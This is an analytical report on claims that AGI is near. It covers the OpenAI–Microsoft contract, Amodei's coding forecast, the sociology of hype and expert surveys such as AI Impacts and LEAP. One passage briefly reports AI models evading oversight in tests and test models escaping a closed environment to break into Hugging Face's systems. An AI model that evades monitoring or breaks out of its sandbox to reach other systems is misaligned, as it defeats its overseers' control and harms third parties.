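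### When AGI was a term in a contract

For years, a declaration of AGI could have affected how much money OpenAI and Microsoft made. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but OpenAI said publicly that those rights covered only technology developed before it reached AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, and its decision could have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable models.

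The two companies also reportedly agreed to define AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites the leaked agreement. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence but doesn't establish it, since a system with narrow abilities could pass if enough people paid for it. A system that matched people at everything could also fail if competitors drove down its price.

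In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models developed after AGI, but OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI. The agreement therefore still gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

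The companies have since removed the contractual trigger. When a reporter at the Astra briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to that trigger. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a passage from The New Stack that the technology commentator Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

The change removes one reason to distrust OpenAI, because announcing AGI no longer frees the company from payments to Microsoft. It also removes the safeguards in the 2025 agreement, under which a panel would have examined the evidence and a powerful partner would have had a financial stake in the outcome. An executive can now welcome the AGI era at a product launch without having to prove anything. Siegler concluded that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term, and warned that such announcements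 would feed the public backlash against AI when people saw that nothing had changed overnight.

### A forecast with a number and a deadline

Other company claims are easier to check. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, predicted that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months. WYSU's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*, an NPR report, looked at the situation in October 2025, shortly after the six months ended.

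The forecast was almost certainly wrong for the software industry as a whole. Some engineers NPR interviewed found the tools excellent for small throwaway programs, but others described untangling AI-written code that colleagues had handed them. An engineer at Amazon was redoing a complicated project by hand after AI tools had produced a "messy blob of code" that nobody understood. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was promoting AI coding, had predicted only that AI might do half the development on one project within a year.

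Amodei maintained that October that his forecast had already come true inside Anthropic. But Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, told NPR only that the tool wrote "most code". He declined to give a percentage because Anthropic was still working out how to measure it precisely.

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. That was 18 months after Amodei's forecast, which had allowed six months at most, although Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier. Anthropic had an interest in reporting a high figure because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. However, a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a securities filing, so the figure deserves more trust than a remark on stage.

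Anthropic is also an unusually favourable case, because its engineers build the tool, know it well and have every reason to use it. A result there shows what is possible for a leading software company, but other companies may take much longer to reach it. Amodei's forecast was too early but right about the direction, at least for his own company.

The share of code written by AI, even if reported correctly, would not show how much work AI had saved. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, and an AI agent then starts adding 900 more. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the programmer types as much as before and also has more to review. Cherny told NPR that an engineer should review every line. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, thought it plausible that AI could write a high percentage of code, but expected the work to need as many people as before or more. He argued that an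 engineer's job is to deliver systems that solve problems, and that typing code is only a means of doing so.

Amodei's forecast also didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it, so people could still argue about it after the deadline. But because he gave a number and a date, people could show that the forecast was wrong for the industry and came true late at his own company. Brockman's remark that people may one day look back on Astra as the first AGI has no deadline or agreed measure.

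### The argument from commercial interest

Many researchers think that companies talk about AGI because it brings in money. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt says businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He applies the same argument to companies' warnings, parodying a company that tells the public its technology is so dangerous that only the company can operate it, which leaves the public dependent on the company.

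The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the term "AGI" is so vague that people can define it to suit their own finances, and that it makes a program that is good at one thing look like an answer to homelessness or climate change. They say politicians who believe this may give AI companies public money and political favours. Their examples are Stargate, a giant American data-centre project, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate later removed the ban.

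The motive is hard to dismiss because the amounts involved are so large. Nvidia expected about a quarter of its business in the following year to come from AI labs that depend on its financial support. Its finance chief acknowledged that some people would call the arrangement "circular financing". If investors stopped believing in the labs' growth, Nvidia could lose sales and its investments could lose value.

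But a claim can be true even if the company making it has a motive to make it, and a company with an excellent product has every reason to advertise it. Hanna and Bender support their case by describing chatbots as programs that are proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. That description is now outdated. About 15 months after their article appeared, Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the typical person needed.

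The people making the claims may also believe them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI at Cambridge University, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies developing them. That would explain why industry leaders and academics disagree so sharply even if everyone is honest. It also makes widespread agreement inside a company weaker evidence than it seems, because people who doubted the approach may never have applied.

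Insiders also know things that outsiders do not. When Altman said in July that AGI was very close, he could draw on what he knew about OpenAI's unreleased models, and Astra did turn out to be a large advance. Such knowledge is more useful for predicting what the next model will do than for deciding whether it counts as AGI, which depends mainly on the definition.

Some statements by AI companies seem to go against their commercial interest. OpenAI slowed Astra's release for extra safety testing after finding that the model might be able to discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. It then gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the strongest of these abilities. It also admitted that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. On launch day, *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026) described Altman as one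 of the industry leaders warning of more ominous AI behaviour in the coming weeks or months.

Kersting's argument can explain the interview, because a frightening warning also advertises a powerful product and costs almost nothing. It explains the delay and the restrictions less well, because they held back a product that customers were ready to pay for. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. In July it had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, so another incident could have been very expensive.

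Altman made a more awkward admission in an interview on 23 August. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he had expected the software industry to change quickly after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, but had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. He still copied and pasted text and kept to-do lists by hand, even though he had Codex. This admission seems unlikely to help OpenAI raise money, so it is more credible than another promise of rapid change. Still, it is more comfortable for OpenAI to blame people's habits than its own products.

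Critics have incentives too. Hanna and Bender's article ends with a reading list that includes their own book, *The AI Con*. Academics who work on other approaches to AI could lose funding and standing if the companies' methods succeed, and journalists know that a headline mocking Huang will attract readers. Critics have far less money at stake than Nvidia, but giving up a public reputation for scepticism can be as hard as giving up an investment.

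## Studies of how hype shapes expert opinion

A company leader's claim that AGI is near may change what researchers, investors and the public expect. Sociologists have studied such effects since the 1990s, often in biotechnology, and a few researchers have now run experiments on AI. The sociological case studies explain how promises influence where money and people go, but there is much less evidence that hype changes what AI experts believe.

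### Promises that attract money and staff

Sociologists of expectations study how promises affect the present, whether or not they later come true. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) calls this looking at the future instead of into it. The paper draws on Harro van Lente, who in the 1990s analysed technological promises as a kind of unspoken contract. Van Lente wrote that promises "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions".

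Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, call expectations "generative" because, if a technology arrives, people's expectations are part of the reason. Researchers first announce that a technology could do something valuable. Funders then offer money, and people move into the field. The researchers now have to deliver, and rival firms feel they must join in or fall behind, so an optional project becomes a requirement.

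The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, notes that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what follows. Brown and Michael studied the transplanting of animal organs into people, which raised great hopes and then ran into problems with rejection and the risk of disease. They point out that entrepreneurs can profit from a rising share price long before anyone knows whether the treatment works. If it fails, investors, patients and governments usually bear the losses.

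### The certainty trough

Promises may not persuade everyone equally. In *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that confidence in a technology varies with distance from the research behind it. The people who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain, because they see what goes wrong in the laboratory. People who use the technology or are committed to it, but don't do the research, are more certain. Uncertainty rises again among people who are hostile to the technology or back a rival. The trough in the title is the low point that committed users occupy on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research.

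Brown and Michael found a similar pattern in their interviews. However, scientists who also raise money make confident claims in public, including to investors, even though they may be uncertain in the laboratory.

Neither theory was about AI, but each suggests what we should find there.

| | If promises drive behaviour | If there is a certainty trough |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | They make bolder claims when seeking money than in private | They are uncertain, because they see experiments fail |
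| Company staff | A shared promise of AGI helps to recruit them and direct their work | Those who sell or manage the products are more certain than those who train the models |
| The public | Their hopes and fears follow the promises that reach them | Keen users are confident, while people who feel threatened by AI are doubtful |

The trough does not mean that researchers are always the best judges. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes less able than users to see their models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to tell producers from users. That distinction is also hard to draw at AI companies, whose engineers both build the models and rely on them to write code.

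*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a small survey that gives a rough test of how hype shapes expert opinion. Field asked 111 AI experts whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, though they knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts than the others.

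The safety researchers' answers fit the trough, since they were more confident about AGI and somewhat further from everyday model-building. But that confidence may also arise because people who already believe AGI is possible have more reason to take up AI safety. Industry respondents did not show the extra confidence we might expect from company staff, although Field surveyed engineers and researchers, not sales teams or executives. The groups were also small, with at most about ten safety researchers and 18 people from industry, and only a tenth of those invited took part.

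### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI attracts an unusual kind of hype, which he calls "deep hype". It rests on the promise that AGI will transform civilisation at some undefined time. Because nobody can check that promise now, deep hype can sustain attention and investment for much longer than ordinary hype about a product or breakthrough, which soon fades.

He read statements and documents by leading promoters of AGI and sorted the uncertainties they contain. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. Five concern its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. He argues that this vagueness protects the promise of AGI, because promoters of a technology that might do almost anything can move on to another use when one disappoints, whereas a drug with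 one purpose can clearly fail.

The timeline examples support the theory only partly. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in 2011 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and Sam Altman, who in September 2024 spoke of superintelligence in "a few thousand days". Both predictions are loose, but they can eventually be checked. If Altman meant 3,000 days, his period ends in December 2032. Belsunces Gonçalves also says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but he does not test this. A researcher could check whether leaders give earlier dates just before they raise money.

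Belsunces Gonçalves calls his work a "theoretical paper", and it does not measure whether the statements changed anyone's opinion or investment. It also does not compare AGI with another distant promise, such as power from nuclear fusion, so we can't tell whether deep hype is specific to AGI.

The paper also argues that AGI hype advances a political programme that is both cyberlibertarian (hostile to government control of technology) and longtermist (focused on the welfare of far-future generations). But it links this programme both to the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes regulating AI, and to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down its development. The argument is hard to disprove if both men count as evidence for it.

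### What AI researchers say about hype

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society in the field, published a report on 17 topics in AI research. The roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired its chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which argues that generative AI is most people's first experience of AI and that they lack the tools to judge claims about it. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) describes a later panel where Brooks discussed the topic with three other researchers, including the prominent critic Gary Marcus.

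The AAAI also surveyed AI researchers. Of those who answered the questions on this topic, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. When asked how the mismatch was hindering research, 74% said hype was driving the direction of research, 12% said theoretical work was suffering and 4% said fewer students were interested in academic research.

Together these answers produce the chapter's figure of 90% who think the mismatch hinders research. But respondents were asked "in what way" it did so, which assumes that it does. The 79% who disagreed that perception matches reality could also include people who think AI is underestimated. The chapter presents the answers as a complaint about exaggeration, which is probably what most respondents meant.

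Only 36% of survey respondents chose to answer this part, and the chapter warns that they were self-selected. Researchers annoyed by hype had more reason to answer. The survey is good evidence that many researchers see hype as a problem, but it can't show how many do or whether hype has changed their own views.

Respondents also supported several remedies. A community project to check claims about AI had 78% support, and one to educate the public, including journalists and investors, had 87%. A majority also wanted a public record of predictions, regularly checked for accuracy. The chapter puts support for the record at 59%, although its figures for "agree" and "strongly agree" add up to 69%.

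### How hype could reach expert opinion

Hype could change opinions simply by attracting attention. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, with 815 members of the US public. They randomly assigned participants to read articles that described AI either in human terms, such as "how they think", or in neutral terms, such as "the mechanisms behind them". The content was otherwise the same. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI, including whether it would match human doctors within 10 to 20 years.

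The human-like wording had little or no immediate effect. The views of a separate group shifted substantially after they read articles warning of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. This suggests that dramatic claims can influence the public more than human-like wording does. But each person read the texts only once, so the experiment can't show how years of headlines would affect people's views.

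Experts may be harder to persuade. Field randomly gave each surveyed expert one of four texts. These included part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI in the near future, and a news article that did not mention AGI. None of the texts significantly changed the experts' beliefs. But each text had only about 28 readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. AI experts have probably also heard most of these arguments before.

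Money could influence experts more slowly. The AAAI respondents who said hype drives research were describing what researchers work on, which may differ from what they believe. A researcher can join a popular project for the salary while doubting its goal. Wilson points out that a bubble brings researchers publicity and resources, and that one careful researcher is unlikely to change how the public sees the field. Individual researchers therefore have little incentive to correct exaggerated claims, even though a crash would hurt them all. None of this evidence shows whether funding changes a researcher's forecasts.

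Hiring can change the average expert opinion even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers expect AGI within ten years. If excitement about the field then attracts 100 newcomers, 60 of whom expect it, the share rises from 30% to 45%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field, for similar reasons. Surveying the same people repeatedly can avoid part of the problem, but few studies have followed individual researchers as they enter or leave AI companies.

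Experts might also shift their opinions towards what they think their colleagues believe. The nearest evidence comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which asked experts what share of citizens would believe, ten years after the first digital mind is created, that digital minds exist, and had them guess their peers' typical answer. AI researchers and policy experts guessed 53.9% on average, close to the true median of 57.5%. So experts can have a good idea of what their colleagues think, which is necessary for conformity but doesn't show that it happens. To test for conformity, researchers could show half of a group of experts their colleagues' forecasts before asking everyone in the group for their own.

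Finally, hype can lead people to dismiss everything under the same name. In Brown and Michael's interviews, researchers who had seen earlier biotechnologies disappoint were sceptical of stem cells too, while potential users judged the new field separately. The researchers' caution was reasonable, but past failures elsewhere are weak evidence of whether a particular new method works. The AAAI chapter describes a similar risk with the term "AI", comparing it to having only the word "vehicle" for both bicycles and nuclear submarines. Someone who hears a foolish claim about one AI system may wrongly doubt all of them. There are plausible examples of this in the history of AI, but no study has measured how often hype causes it.

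### Separating hype from real progress

Experts also change their forecasts because AI systems improve, and they should. But companies publicise their models most heavily when they release better ones. If experts predict an earlier date for AGI after a launch, they may be responding to the model, the publicity or both. Comparing forecasts from before and after the launch can't separate these effects.

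The studies that come closest to connecting real model releases with changes in belief look at investors. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined interest rates on US government bonds around 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. They judged what each release revealed by how AGI forecasts on the forecasting website Metaculus changed around that date. The typical forecast for AGI's arrival moved earlier in 17 cases, which the economists counted as good news about AI progress, and later in the other 13.

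Average long-term rates fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, mainly around the good-news releases. The falls remained large when the economists compared the releases with other events, including major technology conferences. Investors seem to have responded to something about these releases. But Metaculus forecasters see the same launch publicity as everyone else, so changes in their forecasts can't measure progress free from hype. It is also puzzling that rates fell, because in standard theory, investors who expect much faster growth, or human extinction, have less reason to save, which should push rates up.

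Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended an earlier version of their study by adding many more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Interest rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of a closed model but rose by about as much around an open one. There was almost no effect when the two kinds were combined, even though AGI forecasts moved similarly around both. Changes in rates also did not differ meaningfully for better-performing models. If bond markets were mainly responding to news about AI's abilities, we would expect performance to matter.

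A better study would recruit AI experts before a launch and randomly divide them into four groups. One group would test the new model without knowing its name or maker, another would see only the company's publicity, a third would do both, and the last would do neither. All four would forecast the same precisely defined milestones before the experiment, just after it, and again some months later. Comparing how much each group's forecasts changed would let us estimate the separate effects of testing the model and seeing the publicity. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with AI experts.

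Such a study would need more people than Field's survey. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, it would take about 280 experts to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an average effect of five points. The researchers would also need early access to a model, and experts who had not heard rumours about it.

Publicity can contain real information, so the experts should also forecast events due within a year. Researchers could then check whether the publicity made the forecasts more accurate or only more optimistic. The study would still miss the slower process that van Lente described, in which a promise of AGI can attract money for more computing power. If the extra computing power produces better systems, experts will have good reason to expect AGI sooner.

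## Surveys of researchers and expert panels

Journalists often report that experts doubt AGI is near. The surveys behind these reports differ in their questions and respondents, and the dates by which respondents give human-level AI a 50% chance range from 2033 to 2116. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it may come from the wording of the questions and who was willing to answer.

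### A question about a method

Sceptics often cite a survey by the AAAI, a research society, in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). Scaling means training larger models of an existing kind with more data and computing power. Landymore, in *Tip the Scales*, called the result a "resounding rebuff" to the technology industry. The survey had 475 participants, just over half of them in North America. About two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and a fifth were students.

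The question was whether one method would work, and it didn't mention a date. Suppose Ana expects scaling to stall but thinks a new idea will lead to AGI by 2030. Ben thinks scaling will succeed, but only after 40 more years of building data centres. Ana would be among the 76% and Ben would not, even though she expects AGI decades before he does.

The AAAI also asked respondents what minimum share of symbolic AI (methods based on explicit rules and logic) human-level reasoning would need. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half. Many seem to have doubted that neural networks alone could reach human level, but they could still have expected AGI soon from a combination of methods.

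Respondents could also skip topics, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning. If a similar share answered the scaling question, the 76% would represent about 200 people instead of 360.

The phrase "current AI approaches" has also become dated. Astra got its best score on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Respondents might disagree about whether that is a new approach or a larger version of what existed in early 2025.

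### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The research group AI Impacts did ask for dates, in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. The survey left out people who build AI without publishing, including many company engineers, and only 15% of those invited took part. ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, so the dates are now mainly of historical interest.

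AI Impacts gave respondents different versions of the question. It asked 1,714 of them to forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked another 774 to forecast the full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider only what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

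The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, 69 years later. Taken literally, the definitions do not allow HLMI to come first, because a machine that can do every task can also do every job. AI Impacts also found gaps of more than 60 years in its 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why.

Earlier questions in the survey may explain part of the gap. Respondents who forecast full automation first gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They then had to think of a job that machines would be among the last to take over, which would have brought the hardest cases to mind. Respondents who forecast HLMI were not asked these questions, and AI Impacts told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

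80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports another inconsistency in the same survey. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of HLMI by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. These estimates conflict because HLMI could do every task, including those in an AI researcher's job.

The forecasts also depended on whether respondents answered in years or probabilities. AI Impacts asked half of them in how many years a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the others how likely the milestone was after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 17 years away, in about 2040, among people who gave years, and 34 years away, in about 2057, among those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

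Changes between surveys are more informative than any single date because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same. The 50% date for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116 in the roughly 14 months between the last two surveys. AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, but researchers from the two original venues gave very similar answers to the other respondents.

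### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the best current source, partly because it surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year series of surveys, which began in June 2025. The surveys are monthly, according to the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many questions, and about 1,400 members of the US public.

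The institute looked for people at the top of their fields, so its panel leaves out less prominent researchers. The panel also includes few of the people who train the most advanced models. Of the original 339 experts, 20 (about 6%) worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

In the first three waves, an expert's field made little difference to their forecasts. The institute compared its four expert groups in pairs and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. That goes against the popular idea that economists are especially sceptical about AI and industry staff especially optimistic. But the 20 employees of leading AI companies are too few to show how that group differs from everyone else.

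Most of the panel's forecasts fell well short of what company leaders had predicted. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". That May he said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median expert expected US white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% that past trends implied.

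This compares the middle of a large group with some of the boldest statements by individuals. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious in August 2025, saying that something we could reasonably call AGI might be five to ten years away. The experts still predicted more progress than the general public did in 71% of the forecasts that the institute compared.

The experts' answers also varied widely around the median. The most optimistic quarter gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. The least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

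### The spring 2026 forecasts

The panel's AGI dates come from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, assuming it happened, a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

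The year 2050 therefore applies only if AGI arrives this century. To estimate the overall chance by a given year, we can multiply the conditional chance by 80%:

- By 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- By 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- By 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

On these figures, AGI becomes more likely than not in about 2057. The date is approximate because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

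The panel could also vote that AGI exists when it doesn't, or fail to recognise it when it does. The institute plans to run the survey for three years, so there may be no panel left to vote in 2050. A footnote in the institute's summary describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance", which is a higher standard than the 90th-percentile professional in the main definition.

The same wave repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Panellists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among participants who answered both times, the average forecast rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

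The institute compared forecasts from the same people, so new recruits can't explain that rise. The rise is modest, and about 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. Another 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The averages can't show whether better models or more publicity changed people's minds.

In the next two waves, experts forecast what would happen if AI progress by 2030 turned out to be slow or rapid. Neither wave produced a new date for AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert thought rapid progress would raise from 2% to 10% the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of the tenth wave,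 which closed on 7 July 2026. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by only 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. These forecasts don't show how likely the experts think rapid progress is.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

The panel's most widely reported result came from a badly worded question. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. The press contrasted that figure with company leaders' promises, as in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

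But the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, not how probable each scenario was. The pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a share of votes is different from a probability. Someone who predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

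An example based on titotal's figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. The best prediction of the vote share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. On the same assumptions, a predicted share of 23% would imply only a 4% chance of rapid progress. But if the expert thinks only 70% of the panel would recognise rapid progress, and nobody would choose it by mistake, a predicted share of 23% implies a 33% chance.

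Some panellists probably ignored the complication and gave their own probability of rapid progress, as one superforecaster later admitted doing. Nobody can tell how many did so, which makes the 23% hard to interpret.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers also defended the question, pointing out that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the institute could score a predicted vote for accuracy but not a plain probability. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but it doesn't justify leaving out the simpler question, and titotal recommends asking both.

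Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence. He is right about the comparison with company leaders. Even at a 33% chance of rapid progress, the average expert would be far less confident than Amodei, and the employment forecast, which does not use the scenarios, supports the same conclusion.

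Yarrow Bouchard, whom titotal credits with first noticing the mistake, also objected that the slow scenario was far too optimistic for the lowest option. It already assumed that AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and that robots could load dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard argued that this might push respondents towards expecting more progress.

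One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less could still choose "slow". Some panellists even thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Sceptics therefore had an option, but the descriptions could still have influenced people's idea of normal progress. The institute could test this by giving a random half of the panel less ambitious scenarios.

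The programming part of the slow scenario soon looked less extreme. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's blog post on the panel's fifth wave left out important qualifications from the full report. The post was about when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

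### AI safety leaders and selection effects

People who work on the dangers of AI give much earlier dates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting about threats to humanity's survival, asked people due to attend for the year by which there was a 50% chance that "we will have developed AGI". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median answer was 2033, and 73% gave 2035 or earlier. The latest answer was 2045.

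They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. This includes physical work, which LEAP's definition leaves out, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. But LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, since it covers every mainly non-physical occupation and requires a product on the market. Wording alone therefore seems unlikely to explain a difference of 17 years.

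Selection is a more likely explanation. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on its dangers, as with the safety researchers in Field's survey. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see a greater risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control, although the correlation was weak (−0.25). If the same is true of AI researchers generally, a group chosen for its concern about AI will tend to expect AGI early.

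This makes the safety leaders a poor guide to what experts in general think, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. They have probably spent more time on the question than most researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI smarter than humans would arrive.

AI companies likewise tend to attract people who believe in AGI. To reduce this bias, 80,000 Hours recommends also looking at a wider group of AI researchers, including academics. But academics may know less about the newest systems.

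Who chooses to answer can also skew a survey's results. AI Impacts paid its respondents and revealed little about the subject before they agreed to take part, so that people with strong opinions about AGI would not be more likely to respond. Its checks found no bias large enough to change the results much. The AAAI let people choose their topics, so its results on both scaling and hype may overrepresent people with strong opinions on those topics.

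### Do experts doubt that AGI is near?

| Respondents | Milestone | Even chance by | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI survey, published March 2025 | AGI through scaling current approaches | No date asked | People who skipped the topic; few from industry |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 | Engineers who don't publish; the 85% who did not respond |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines can do every job | 2116 | The same groups |
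| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Less prominent researchers; most staff of leading AI companies |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 | People without a strong forecasting record |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI can do over 90% of 2025 roles | 2033 | People less worried about AI |

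It is fair to say that "experts doubt AGI is near" if "near" means by 2030. The typical LEAP expert gives AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, and even among the safety leaders, only 22% gave it a 50% chance by 2030. If "near" means within ten years, the typical LEAP expert still doubts it, but most of the safety leaders do not. If it means within the lifetime of a child born today, the statement is wrong, because the median LEAP expert gives AGI an 80% chance this century. The AAAI's 76% does not support the statement under any of these definitions.

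These answers could already be out of date, because all of them came before the release of Astra in September 2026. The panel may also have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the institute's experts underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. But that doesn't necessarily mean AGI will come sooner than they think. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the 2025 results about equally well.

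Experts who expect a long wait for AGI can still think highly of AI tools. In the wave with a median year of 2050, 72.7% of experts expected AI to make people in the United States better at solving problems over the next 20 years. Two waves later, the median expert estimated that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. The institute did not ask users themselves.

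## What people who work with the tools report

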